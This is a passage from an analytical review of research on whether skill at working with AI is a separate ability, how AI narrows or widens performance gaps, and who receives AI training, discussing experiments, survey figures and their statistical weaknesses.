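The last row is the fairest comparison, because even solo ability doesn't correlate perfectly with itself from one round to the next. The correlation of 0.64 is modestly lower than 0.82, and the intervals for the two figures overlap. But the people with more solo answers were probably those who had to commit to an answer before consulting the AI, which may itself have tied their results with AI to their solo ability. The model with two abilities predicted better in this smaller group too. Collaborative ability therefore seems partly separate, but how separate is uncertain, since solo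 ability accounts for about 12% of its variation by the lower correlation and 41% by the higher one.

### How one gap narrows and another opens

Riedl and Weidmann report that AI reduces the variance in performance by 59%, from 1.39 to 0.58. The SD, the unit for most of the gaps in earlier sections, falls by 35%, from 1.18 to 0.76. Part of the fall comes from the ceiling on multiple-choice scores. The starting SD of 1.18 also doesn't match the 0.85 in the paper's appendix, and a smaller starting spread would mean less narrowing.

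A second, more detailed model shows what becomes of each kind of advantage. It divides collaborative ability into a part that goes with solo ability and a separate part that doesn't. Suppose an average person has a 50% chance on some question. Someone with one more unit of solo ability has log-odds of 1 when working alone, or a 73% chance. With AI, the same advantage adds only 0.46 to the log-odds. On a question that an average person with AI has a 50% chance of getting right, the stronger person's chance is

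1 / (1 + e^(−0.46)) = 61%

The lead has shrunk from 23 points to 11. The separate part of collaborative ability adds 0.65 to the log-odds with AI, which gives a 66% chance. That 0.65 is for one SD of the separate part, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.46, which is for one log-odds unit of solo ability. One SD of solo ability is either 0.85 or 1.18 units, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right, so it adds either 0.39 or 0.54 with AI.

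| Advantage over an average person, whose chance is 50% | Chance alone | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One log-odds unit of solo ability | 73% | 61% |
| One SD of solo ability | 70% to 76% | 60% to 63% |
| One SD of the separate part of collaborative ability | 50% | 66% |

The 50% in the last row is true by definition, because the model defines the separate part as unrelated to how well people do alone. When people work with AI, the two kinds of ability matter about equally. The separate part looks slightly more valuable, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

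This is why Riedl and Weidmann describe AI as both narrowing gaps and rewarding skill. AI substitutes for solo ability by supplying answers people couldn't find themselves. By their model's estimate, people with GPT-4o correctly answered about 70% of the questions they would have got wrong alone, with little difference between the weakest third (70%) and the strongest (72%). Weaker people gained more because they had more wrong answers to correct.

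Riedl and Weidmann argue that AI strictly complements the part of collaborative skill that is separate from solo ability, because that part helps more on questions the AI handles well. On a question that is one SD easier than average for GPT-4o, one SD of it adds about 1.15 to the log-odds of a correct answer instead of 0.65, which raises the chance from 50% to 76%. Solo ability helps equally whether the AI is strong or weak on a question. Riedl and Weidmann infer that collaborative skill will matter more as models get stronger. The evidence for these interactions is thinner than for the two abilities themselves. A direct test of the interactions gives a p-value of about 0.01, but adding them improved the statistical model's predictions of unseen answers by little more than one standard error.

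### What the skill may consist of

Skill with AI helps most on questions the AI can answer, which seems odd because definitions of AI literacy stress catching its mistakes. Chang and colleagues found a possible reason in more than 300 conversations where the user got a question wrong, although GPT-4o always answered it correctly when given the full text. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong one in 21%. People had usually asked something related but different, often leaving out a fact the problem depended on.

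Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to put the question in their own words. The researchers reasoned that a person with a real question usually has it in their head, with nothing to paste. That is realistic for a manager who wants to know why a customer left, but not for someone who has the question in an email. For that person, part of what this experiment counts as collaborative ability may be patience in retyping.

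The missing paste button also affects the claim that people and AI achieved more together than either did alone. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o got 71% right by itself, fewer than people using it. But that test made the model answer with a single letter and no working. Chang and colleagues also let it answer freely:

| Questions | People alone | GPT-4o, one letter | GPT-4o, answering freely | People with GPT-4o |
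|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| Secondary school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| University maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral judgement | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| All 396 questions | 58% | 71% | 87% | 78% |

The last column is for people who could consult GPT-4o immediately, and the bottom row weights each subject by its number of questions. In mathematics and physics, GPT-4o did better when given the full question directly than when a person used it to answer, so the AI floor was higher than most participants' scores. Moral judgement was the only subject in which people with GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o alone, and that difference may be due to chance.

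Some of Riedl and Weidmann's evidence for joint gains rests on the weaker baseline. They found that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve, but they identified those questions with the one-letter test, so GPT-4o could have solved some of them if given room to work through them. Their more detailed model, which uses the free answers, estimates that on questions both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, the pair beat the more accurate of the two by 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). Some gain from collaboration therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the headline gains of 16 and 24 points.

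Skill with AI may also partly reflect how readily people defer to it. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,338 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't talk to it, and 283 people worked alone. People with the AI did worse than people alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong. On two of the three tasks, participants differed almost as much in how far they followed the AI as in how good their judgement was. Someone who defers a lot will seem skilled with a reliable AI and unskilled with an unreliable one. In ChatBench each person used a single model in one sitting, so nobody knows whether the people who did well with GPT-4o would have done well with another model or on another day. CollabSkill paired workers with several agents but has no record of how they worked alone.

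### Working out what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann think that people who collaborate well with AI are good at perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. Psychologists call this theory of mind, and in earlier research it predicted who did well in human teams. To measure it, Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 read each person's messages to the chatbot and rate the signs of perspective-taking from 0 to 5. People scored higher if they supplied facts the AI lacked, said how much they already knew or challenged a doubtful answer. They scored lower if they typed "answer this question" without saying which question.

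People rated higher on perspective-taking did better with AI. The rating had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that is separate from solo ability, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that part. Its link with solo performance was weaker and may be due to chance. The ratings also varied from question to question for the same person, and the AI's reply tended to be better when someone showed more perspective-taking than usual. A fixed trait, such as years of experience with chatbots, wouldn't explain this within-person pattern.

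The ratings are hard to interpret because they come from the prompts. A prompt that supplies the missing facts produces a better answer whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew, and Riedl and Weidmann say they can't rule this out with their design. The chat logs from the Argentine experiment have a similar weakness.

The original rating also rewarded small courtesies such as "hello" and "thanks". When Riedl and Weidmann tried a narrower rating without them, the extra benefit with AI rose from 0.65 to 1.53 log-odds per rating point, which they read as a stronger link. But the narrower ratings were much less spread out (an SD of 0.37 instead of 0.94). Per SD, the benefit is 0.61 with the original rating and 0.57 with the narrower one, so the courtesies don't explain the link, but removing them didn't strengthen it either. The interval around the original estimate only just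 excludes zero, and it includes zero under some other reasonable starting assumptions.

Rating people's thoughts from chat logs is also hard. In Riedl and Weidmann's check, individual human raters barely agreed with one another (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), though averages over about five raters were consistent. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed moderately with those averages. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), which extracts users' habits from their conversations with AI, found that language models can score only some habits reliably. Its human raters agreed least about how specifically a user had described the context of a task, which is close to what raters have to judge when they rate perspective-taking.

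### Students who studied with ChatGPT

Anand and Idan measure skill with AI as AI interaction competence. Their students studied language models for at least three hours a day over three days, using either only the free version of ChatGPT or anything except language models. Everyone then took a 28-question multiple-choice exam with one page of notes.

Of the 179 students who enrolled, those with ChatGPT who finished scored 0.56 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those without it who finished scored 0.48. The difference is about a third of an SD. To find out who gained most, Anand and Idan tested whether the benefit of ChatGPT varied with students' characteristics:

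| Characteristic | Did the benefit of ChatGPT vary with it? |
|---|---|
| Grade average | No detectable difference (p = 0.59) |
| Score on an exam before the study period | No detectable difference (p = 0.2) |
| AI interaction competence | Larger benefit with more competence (p < 0.05) |

They conclude that competence with AI has replaced grades and prior knowledge as the "decisive moderator", which is more than the results support. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference by grades or prior knowledge, and a p-value of 0.2 for one characteristic and just under 0.05 for another doesn't show that the second matters more. The paper gives no estimate of how much extra benefit each point of competence brought, so readers can't judge whether the effect is large. It also reports that prior knowledge did matter in combination with competence, as novices gained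 more than advanced students, but only if they were good at using ChatGPT.

The measure of competence is a bigger problem. According to the methods section, students rated their own competence in a survey before the experiment. According to the results section, they were never asked to rate it, and Anand and Idan inferred it from behaviour, but that section doesn't describe the behaviour or how they scored it. If it was a self-rating, it may mostly reflect confidence, since self-ratings of AI literacy barely correlate with scores on knowledge tests. If they inferred it from how students used ChatGPT during the three days, a high score could be a sign that studying was going well, and the students without ChatGPT would have had no comparable score.

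The exam's subject adds to the doubt, because someone who understands language models probably writes better prompts and also scores higher on an exam about them. Competence correlated at 0.46 with scores on the exam taken before the study period. Anand and Idan adjusted for those scores, but a 15-question exam is only a rough measure of prior knowledge.

The higher dropout rate without ChatGPT could bias the comparison either way. If weaker students left, the group without ChatGPT looked too good and the true benefit is larger than 0.08, but if stronger students left, the benefit is smaller. The dropouts matter even more for the claim about competence, because students who were good with ChatGPT but were assigned to the group without it had the most reason to leave.

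The exam also measured what students had learned, not what they could produce with AI. A worker who uses an assistant to draft a contract may need a good contract but have no need to learn contract law. Someone can be excellent at getting a finished draft out of ChatGPT but bad at learning from it, and an exam would mark them down for learning little.

### The roadmap

Anand and Idan also tested whether guidance can make up for a lack of skill. They randomly divided the novices in the ChatGPT group into four groups, counting as a novice anyone who had answered fewer than 8 of the 15 questions correctly in the first exam. One group received a roadmap listing the essential topics and the best order to study them in.

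| Novices with ChatGPT | Average score | SD |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 0.38 | 0.22 or 0.23 |
| Roadmap of topics | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Four hours of study a day instead of three | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The paper reports no result for the fourth group, who were allowed to study together. An extra hour a day made no difference. Students with the roadmap scored higher, and their scores were much closer together. The roadmap seemed to help the least competent students most, as one would expect if skill with AI is partly knowing what to ask next, which the roadmap tells them. If so, an employer could give beginners a checklist of questions for a task instead of first teaching everyone to write better prompts.

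But the evidence for this is weak. Both the higher scores and the extra benefit for less competent students had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. Even if half of all the students had been in the ChatGPT group and all of them had been novices, each of the four groups would have had only about 22 people, and the real number was lower. A few very low scores in the group without help could account for much of the difference in spread. The roadmap also came from people who knew what the exam was about, so it may have helped by pointing students to the right topics, whatever tool they used. A group with the roadmap but without ChatGPT would have shown whether the roadmap makes up for a lack of skill with AI or is simply good teaching.

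### Knowing when to take advice

Other researchers have studied a narrower skill, knowing how good you are at a task, which they could measure before people got any help. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026), in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, had people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. AI helped less accurate people more. Among equally accurate people, it was more helpful to those whose confidence matched their accuracy, and people who knew they were bad at the task gained the most. People who are often wrong will take good advice if they know their judgment is poor, but ignore it if they feel certain. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone judged their own ability correctly, AI would narrow the gaps between people nearly twice as much as it does now.

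Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists who judged their own accuracy equally well, those who were one SD more accurate improved by 0.69 percentage points less. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one SD closer to their accuracy improved by 0.49 points more, almost as much as the average benefit of AI. These are associations, and the one for confidence could be due to chance under some alternative analyses, such as one using a finer measure of how well confidence matched accuracy. The evidence also isn't fully independent, because Martin and Weidmann both took part in the study of photographs.

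This skill resembles calibrated reliance, which several definitions include in AI literacy. But it is a form of self-knowledge that would help people use a colleague's advice just as well, and they could have it without ever having used a chatbot.

Broader measures of AI literacy have produced weaker evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared people with different levels of AI literacy and subject knowledge. Of 20 measures of how they worked with an AI assistant, only the rate at which they identified appliances differed clearly between the groups. AI literacy drove that difference, which the paper treats as evidence that literacy helps people judge what the AI tells them. But 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false positive on average even if the groups did not differ, so the result may be due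 to chance.

### How far the studies agree

Riedl and Weidmann, like Anand and Idan, find that results with AI depend on something that ordinary measures of ability miss. Weaker solo performers gained more in the first study, while grades and prior knowledge made no detectable difference in the second. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because participants in the first study could use the AI while answering, whereas those in the second had only what they had learned from it.

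Riedl and Weidmann have the stronger evidence that skill with AI is partly a separate ability, though only for short quiz questions and models from 2024. Their study can't show that this ability decides who gains, because they infer the ability from the same answers it would have to explain. A high κ means that a person did well with AI, after allowing for the difficulty of the questions. To predict who gains, researchers need a measure of skill taken before the gain. Anand and Idan meant to provide one, but readers can't tell what theirs measured.

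A decisive study would begin by measuring both abilities properly. At best, when a question exactly matches a person's ability, each answer carries 0.25 units of information on the log-odds scale. After n such questions, the error variance is 4/n, and the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people is

reliability = V / (V + 4/n)

where V is the variance of ability. With an SD of 0.85 or 1.18, three questions give a reliability of 0.35 or 0.51. Reaching 0.8, a common standard, takes 23 questions or 12. Real work needs more, because a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, as Peh and colleagues point out. Even 12 half-hour tasks alone and 12 with AI would take each participant 12 hours.

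The researchers would then need to use those scores to predict how much the same people gain from AI on new tasks, weeks later and with a different model. The tasks would need to come from people's jobs and have a low AI floor. The researchers would also need enough people with equal solo ability but different collaborative ability, since only that comparison separates the two abilities.

Even if skill with AI predicts who gains from it, only an experiment that assigns training at random can show whether raising someone's skill raises their gains.

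## Does training in AI use change who gains, and who gets it?

Many experiments give some workers an AI tool and others none, but very few give everyone the tool and train only some of them. Researchers often provide the tool and the training together. *Upskilling in Data Science with GenAI* (Abbadi, 2024), for example, describes a planned data-science trial at Boston Consulting Group in which one group would get ChatGPT-4 and less than 30 minutes of training. If that group did better, nobody could tell whether the tool or the training was responsible.

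The few experiments that separate the effect of training from the effect of access to AI suggest that short training can improve work on tasks AI does well. They provide little evidence on whether weaker or stronger workers gain more from the training.

### A prompting overview for consultants

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also tested training in the Boston Consulting Group experiment that compared work with and without GPT-4. Some consultants got GPT-4 alone, while others also got a prompting overview, a set of videos and documents that showed effective ways to use the tool. The researchers assigned consultants at random, so the difference between the two groups measures what the overview added.

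Of the 758 consultants, 385 developed an idea for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could do well from simple prompts. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. GPT-4 got the answer wrong when it had only the instructions and the materials.

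| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: marks for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe task, the overview raised quality by about 0.18 points, roughly an eighth of the gain from GPT-4 alone. This improvement is small but probably not due to chance. An employer who tested only this kind of task would conclude that the training worked.

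On the brand task, consultants who had seen the overview were right less often than those who had GPT-4 alone. With groups of about 120, chance would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, so the overview may not have done any harm. But it clearly didn't protect people from GPT-4's mistake. Consultants who had seen the overview also finished about five minutes sooner, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Perhaps they got better-looking answers, trusted them more and spent less time on the interviews. A course may improve people's prompts without making them better at checking the answers.

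The experiment can't show clearly who gained most from the overview. Weaker consultants gained more from GPT-4, but that result combines everyone who had the tool, with and without the overview, so it describes the benefit of the tool. On the shoe task, scores varied less among consultants with GPT-4 and the overview (SD 0.52) than among those with GPT-4 alone (SD 0.61). This could mean the overview mostly helped those who would otherwise have scored low, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

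### Treating Copilot as a thought partner

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training among 388 employees of the retailer Gap, all of whom could use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. One group got standard training on Copilot's interface, abilities and basic prompts. Trainers encouraged the other group to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" instead of a search engine, and had them practise improving an answer over several prompts. The researchers work for Microsoft.

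Each employee then wrote a response to people worried about what AI at Gap would mean for privacy, jobs and energy use. An AI model marked the responses out of 20. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Since 68% of all responses got full marks, there was little room for scores to improve. Human markers were much stricter, giving an average of 11.8.

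After seeing how many people had full marks, Farach and colleagues compared the share in each group. Among people who handed in a response, 77% had full marks after thought-partner training and 62% after standard training. But 55% of the thought-partner group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the standard group. Counting all 194 people in each group, 67 in the thought-partner group (35%) and 76 in the standard group (39%) handed in a response with full marks, so the apparent advantage of thought-partner training disappears.

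The timing of the sessions also weakens the comparison. The standard group trained in the morning and the thought-partner group in the afternoon. The afternoon group had also just finished a frustrating exercise in which pairs had to discuss a plan on a video call and have Copilot draft it from the transcript, while the morning pairs had worked however they liked.

The afternoon pairs averaged 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for the morning pairs, and 27% produced no document, against 4% in the morning. Many afternoon pairs couldn't get the call to work. The AI marker also gave long documents higher scores, but adjusting for length removed only a third of the difference. A fixed procedure can therefore make results worse overall, even though a simple roadmap of topics seemed to help Anand and Idan's novices.

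### Learning where to use AI

Most definitions of AI literacy include deciding which work to give to AI, but courses on prompting may barely cover it. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, tests teaching this skill to 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers randomly chose some of them to learn how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. According to *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the study, both groups got the same $25,000 package of credits and tools and the same weekly technical training. The chosen firms also had workshops on case studies and could attend classes with founders who had built their companies around AI.

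The firms that learned from others found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. These are the largest benefits in any of the training experiments. Both groups had learned how to operate AI, so the benefits came from examples of what to do with it.

Revenue gains were largest among firms at or above the 90th percentile, but the commentary reports that neither the founders' technical background nor the firm's progress before the programme predicted who gained. These findings are compatible. For example, if 50 similar startups attend a workshop and five happen to find an excellent use for AI, revenue will rise mostly at the top, even though nobody could have predicted which five. The programme would then widen the gaps between firms without favouring those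 that started ahead.

Startup founders can reorganise a whole company in a month, but an accounts clerk usually can't change who does what. A trial in Chile is closer to ordinary work. Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, planned to offer a short, free online course to half of about 900 owners of very small businesses. The course teaches marketing, stock control, record-keeping and financial planning through examples that use AI prompts. The researchers planned to measure prompt-writing skill, revenue and profits two and six months later, so if profits rise, they can check whether AI skill rose too. But the other half get no course, so an improvement could come from the bookkeeping advice rather than the AI training. The trial's registration, from October 2025, contains no results.

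### Whether people learn the skill

A course can only change who gains from AI if people learn something from it, and some courses seem to teach people mainly to pass the course. *Prompt Coach* (2026) describes an AI tutor that teaches software developers to write prompts. The developers' prompts scored higher afterwards, and all participants said they had improved. But the AI that scored the prompts used the same model and instructions as the tutor's evaluator, so the developers may have learned to write prompts that this evaluator scores highly. Evidence that their code improved would be more convincing.

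The study also found almost no correlation (0.11) between developers' first scores and their years of experience. If senior developers are no better at prompting than juniors, there is no obvious reason a prompting course would help one group more than the other.

The US Navy's course for robot operators shows the reverse problem. Bogart and colleagues found that trainees improved on the quizzes after each unit, but the course didn't clearly raise scores on general AI literacy tests. The trainees may have learned things the general tests don't cover, or remembered the material only long enough for each quiz. Neither study had a randomly chosen untrained group.

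Courses on checking AI output can also fail by making people too suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) notes that earlier courses on spotting AI-generated faces made people better at recognising fakes but worse at recognising real photographs. Its own brief course, in which experts taught analysts what flaws to look for, also improved their accuracy on real images. Spotting fake pictures is very different from using an AI assistant, but a course on checking an assistant's drafts could have the same effect.

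A school study provides a useful design for testing workplace courses. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but unknown to the pupils, half the prompts left out important information. The researchers could count how often pupils replaced a bad prompt or asked a follow-up question after a poor answer.

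The problems also differed from the workshop examples, so pupils couldn't succeed by repeating what they had practised. An employer could do the same by giving staff a template for a customer letter that omits the customer's contract terms. Pupils' self-ratings did not reliably predict how they behaved, which is another reason to record behaviour.

The study had weaknesses that a workplace trial should avoid. School timetables decided which classes got the workshop, so those classes may already have differed from the others. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less keen than the rest, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

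### What practice alone does

Most people learn AI tools by using them. Anthropic (2026) reports that, in conversations from one week of February 2026, people with more experience of its assistant, Claude, attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. According to PPC Land, the experienced users had used Claude for at least six months.

Experienced users turned to AI for tasks such as AI research and revising manuscripts, while newcomers asked for haikus or sports scores. The Decoder reports that experienced users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher. The gap falls to 3 points when similar tasks are compared, and is about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the user's country. The Decoder concludes that skill with AI improves with practice, which may well be true, but these figures don't establish it.

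An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 people sign up for an assistant. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, and nobody ever gets better at it. The newcomers' average is 70%. People who often fail are more likely to give up, so after six months 35 of the stronger half and 15 of the weaker half are still using it. If they all have the same number of conversations, the average among those who remain is

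(35 × 80% + 15 × 60%) / 50 = 74%

The experienced users do 4 points better than the newcomers even though no one has learned anything. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. Early users may also have differed from the start, for example because more of them were programmers. Anthropic's report discusses both possibilities as well as learning by doing, according to the online summary *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

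Following the same people from their first week would show whether they improve, but researchers would still need to know why some of them stopped using AI. The measure of success covers only what happens in a conversation, so it doesn't show whether a manager later rejected the resulting report. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because in many sessions agents now carry out long tasks.

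Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, are studying thousands of sales and support staff at a technology company. During 2024 and 2025, the company randomly gave some of them AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and suggests what to say. The trial should help show whether gains arise because workers improve or because less productive workers leave. The researchers also want to know whether effects vary with skill and length of service.

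The trial randomises access to the tools, so it can show what people learn by using them but not what a course would add. The registration, last updated in May, lists an end date of 31 December 2026 and contains no results. The researchers registered the trial after the company had finished the experiment and analysed some sales results, so registration offers less protection than usual against choosing outcomes that look good.

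The support agents worked faster even when their AI tool broke down, which is better evidence that practice teaches something. But they may have learned how to answer customers rather than how to use AI.

### Who uses AI at work

If people do learn by practice, those who start early get ahead, and in the United States early users are mostly well paid. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports the results of a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of a representative sample of Americans in November 2025. Of those with jobs, 39% had used AI tools at work in the previous 12 months.

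| Workers | Used AI at work in the past year |
|---|---|
| With a college degree | 58.7% |
| Without a college degree | 22.9% |
| Earning over $200,000 a year | 66.3% |
| Earning under $50,000 a year | 15.9% |
| Full-time | 42.7% |
| Part-time | 24.7% |

Some of this difference reflects the work, since a cleaner has fewer uses for a chatbot than a lawyer. But 37% of workers said their workplace didn't offer AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibited them. Use outside work follows a similar pattern. In *Who Benefits From AI?*, Bailey (2026) describes US Census data in which 77% of adults in households with incomes of $150,000 or more had used AI in the past two months, compared with 42% of those in households below $25,000.

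Employers also affect AI use among people with similar jobs. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in occupations where chatbots ought to be useful, such as accounting and journalism. Workers saw considerable potential in ChatGPT, but employers' restrictions and a lack of training often held them back, according to Global Relay's *ChatGPT use depends on employer restrictions and training, study finds*. Humlum told Reworked, a site about the workplace, that use varies hugely within workplaces and that some employers explicitly expect staff to use the tools. He recommends encouraging and training workers, including in how to check facts.

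The Danish evidence is weaker on whether encouragement makes people more productive, because employers didn't choose at random whom to encourage and probably encourage AI use where it is already useful. Gains among the Danish workers were modest, with almost no change in pay or hours, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*. Employers may also matter less in future. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), on European workers, notes that generative AI is cheap and easy enough for people to use without their employer's help.

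AI use need not be unequal when an employer gives the same tool to everyone doing the same job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where agents could choose whether to use an assistant's suggestions. Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings used the suggestions more. On average, agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats, so most of the potential benefit still depended on whether they chose to use the tool.

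### How a tool that narrows gaps can widen them

A tool that helps weaker workers more than stronger ones can still leave the weaker group further behind if fewer of them use it. Suppose graduates write 20 reports a week and non-graduates write 12. An AI assistant adds 4 reports a week for a graduate who uses it and 6 for a non-graduate who does.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
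| Nobody uses AI | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Everybody uses AI | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 60% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates use AI | 22.4 | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| The same, after a course that adds 2 reports for every user | 23.6 | 13.6 | 10 |
| 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates use AI | 22.4 | 14.4 | 8 |

An experiment that gave everyone the assistant would report that it narrowed the gap from 8 to 6. In the economy as a whole, the gap has grown to 9.2. It narrows only if

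share of non-graduates using AI × their gain > share of graduates using AI × their gain

Non-graduates gain one and a half times as much from the assistant as graduates, so they would have to use it at least two thirds as often to keep the gap from rising above 8.

Real figures give a similar result. If the less and more educated groups in Cruces and colleagues' Argentine experiment used AI as often as American workers without and with degrees, respectively, the gap between them would grow from 0.55 SD to about 0.75 SD. This is only an illustration, because it applies results from a ten-minute task in Argentina to a year's work in the United States. People who use AI by choice may also benefit more than those who don't.

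The last two rows of the table show that the effect of training depends on whom it reaches. A course that improves every user's results by the same amount widens the gap between graduates and non-graduates, because more graduates are users. Getting more non-graduates to start using AI narrows the gap, even if the course teaches them only how to begin. An employer who wants to narrow gaps should therefore first train people who have never used the tool. The experiments with consultants and Gap staff couldn't detect this benefit, because everyone in the trained groups already had the tool.

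### Who gets training

Few workers are offered AI training. In the New York Fed's survey, 38% of employed people said such training was important to them, but only 15.9% said their employer offered it. The share with training may be lower, since some workers may not have taken what they were offered. In a late-2025 poll reported in Human Resources Director's *Employers now have an obligation to build AI skills* (2026), 42% of employees said their employer expected them to learn AI on their own.

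One reason employers hold back on training is that a trained worker can take the skill to a competitor. In the same poll, 55% of employees said that access to AI training or certification would make them more likely to stay, but they may not act on that when a better offer arrives. The problem is greatest for skills that are useful to any employer, such as checking an AI assistant's figures. This is a reason for governments to pay for some of the training.

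The New York Fed also asked workers without access to training how much of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. Liberty Street Economics reports an average of 11.4%, but the answers were highly skewed, and about 61% would give up nothing. Workers who already had access wanted 24.2% more pay on average to accept a job without it. These choices were hypothetical, and people usually demand more to give up a benefit than they would pay to get it. Workers without a degree were willing to pay significantly more for training than graduates, although they use AI less and have less access to it.

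Of the people who said AI training wasn't important to them, 48.5% didn't expect to use AI in their job. Some may be right, but others may have jobs that AI could help with and have never seen it do so. An optional course won't reach them.

Managers often decide who gets AI training, and they may favour people who already use AI or seem promising. Caliendo, Huber and Pfeifer (2026), in *Employer Provided AI-Training*, plan to give managers at about 2,000 German firms randomly varied descriptions of workers. This should show whether managers would give equally suitable workers different chances of training, for example because of their age or education.

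Surveys that compare trained and untrained workers can't separate the effect of training from choices about who gets it. HR Dive reports research by the London School of Economics and the consultancy Protiviti in which 93% of employees with AI training used AI at work, compared with 57% of those without. But employers may have trained the people whose jobs already involved AI. Bailey cites Google research in which a single training session tripled daily AI use among women in Britain, but that could mean a rise from 2% to 6%, and Google benefits when people use AI more.

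A trial at a large European bank should provide better evidence. Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, planned to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to four equal groups. One group gets short, specialised training, one gets emails that encourage use and share examples, one gets both and one gets neither. Because half of the staff get training, researchers can use everyone to estimate its effect. They can also check whether training works better with the emails.

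The bank trial focuses especially on "laggards", employees who have access to AI but haven't made it part of their work. They are the people most likely to matter for the gap. But the trial's main outcome is the number of messages they send to OpenAI's tools, which doesn't show whether their work improved. The investigators include staff of OpenAI and the bank BBVA. The trial was due to end on 31 October 2026, and its results do not seem to be out yet.

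### Does training lead to better jobs?

In *(404) Job Not Found*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Oduro and Akanegbu (2026) are sceptical about what courses can do for people looking for work. They write that many workers, especially from disadvantaged backgrounds, take online courses and bootcamps to "get a foot in the door" and end up in short-term, insecure jobs with low pay. Others can't take courses because everyday responsibilities leave them no time. They argue that AI training is most valuable when governments also address the conditions in which people live and work.

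People with a second job or children to look after may struggle to attend even a free evening course. Better-off workers may learn on paid time, so a programme that is open to everyone can still mostly help people who were already ahead. Paying people to attend, or providing childcare, may do more to narrow the gap than improving the lessons. Training also doesn't create vacancies. If a town trains 100 people for ten office jobs, at least 90 will have to look elsewhere, however well they learned.

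But poor jobs after a course don't show that the course failed. People who turn to a bootcamp have often been struggling to find steady work, and without training they might have had worse jobs or none. The interviews and case studies that describe these struggles don't compare participants with similar people who didn't take the course, so they can't measure its effect. There is also some evidence that courses help people at a disadvantage. In Stephany and colleagues' experiment, for example, a university AI certificate made office assistants without a degree more likely to have their CV chosen. But the experiment ended there, so it can't show whether the job would last.

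The argument also applies less well to people who already have jobs. A payroll clerk who learns to check an AI assistant's calculations doesn't need help getting hired, and may save time the next day. Either the clerk or the employer could benefit from that time.

When a free course for job-seekers has more applicants than places, researchers can measure at low cost how much the training helps. The organisers can draw names at random, and a year later researchers can compare the pay and job security of applicants who got a place with those of applicants who didn't.

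## Will better AI make the skill matter more or less?

A course in AI use has to stay useful for years while AI keeps improving. If new tools need less guidance, much of what the course teaches will soon be out of date. But people who can direct and check AI tools may become more valuable if the tools can handle larger tasks. Both changes are under way, and they affect different parts of AI literacy.

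### Prompting techniques are losing value

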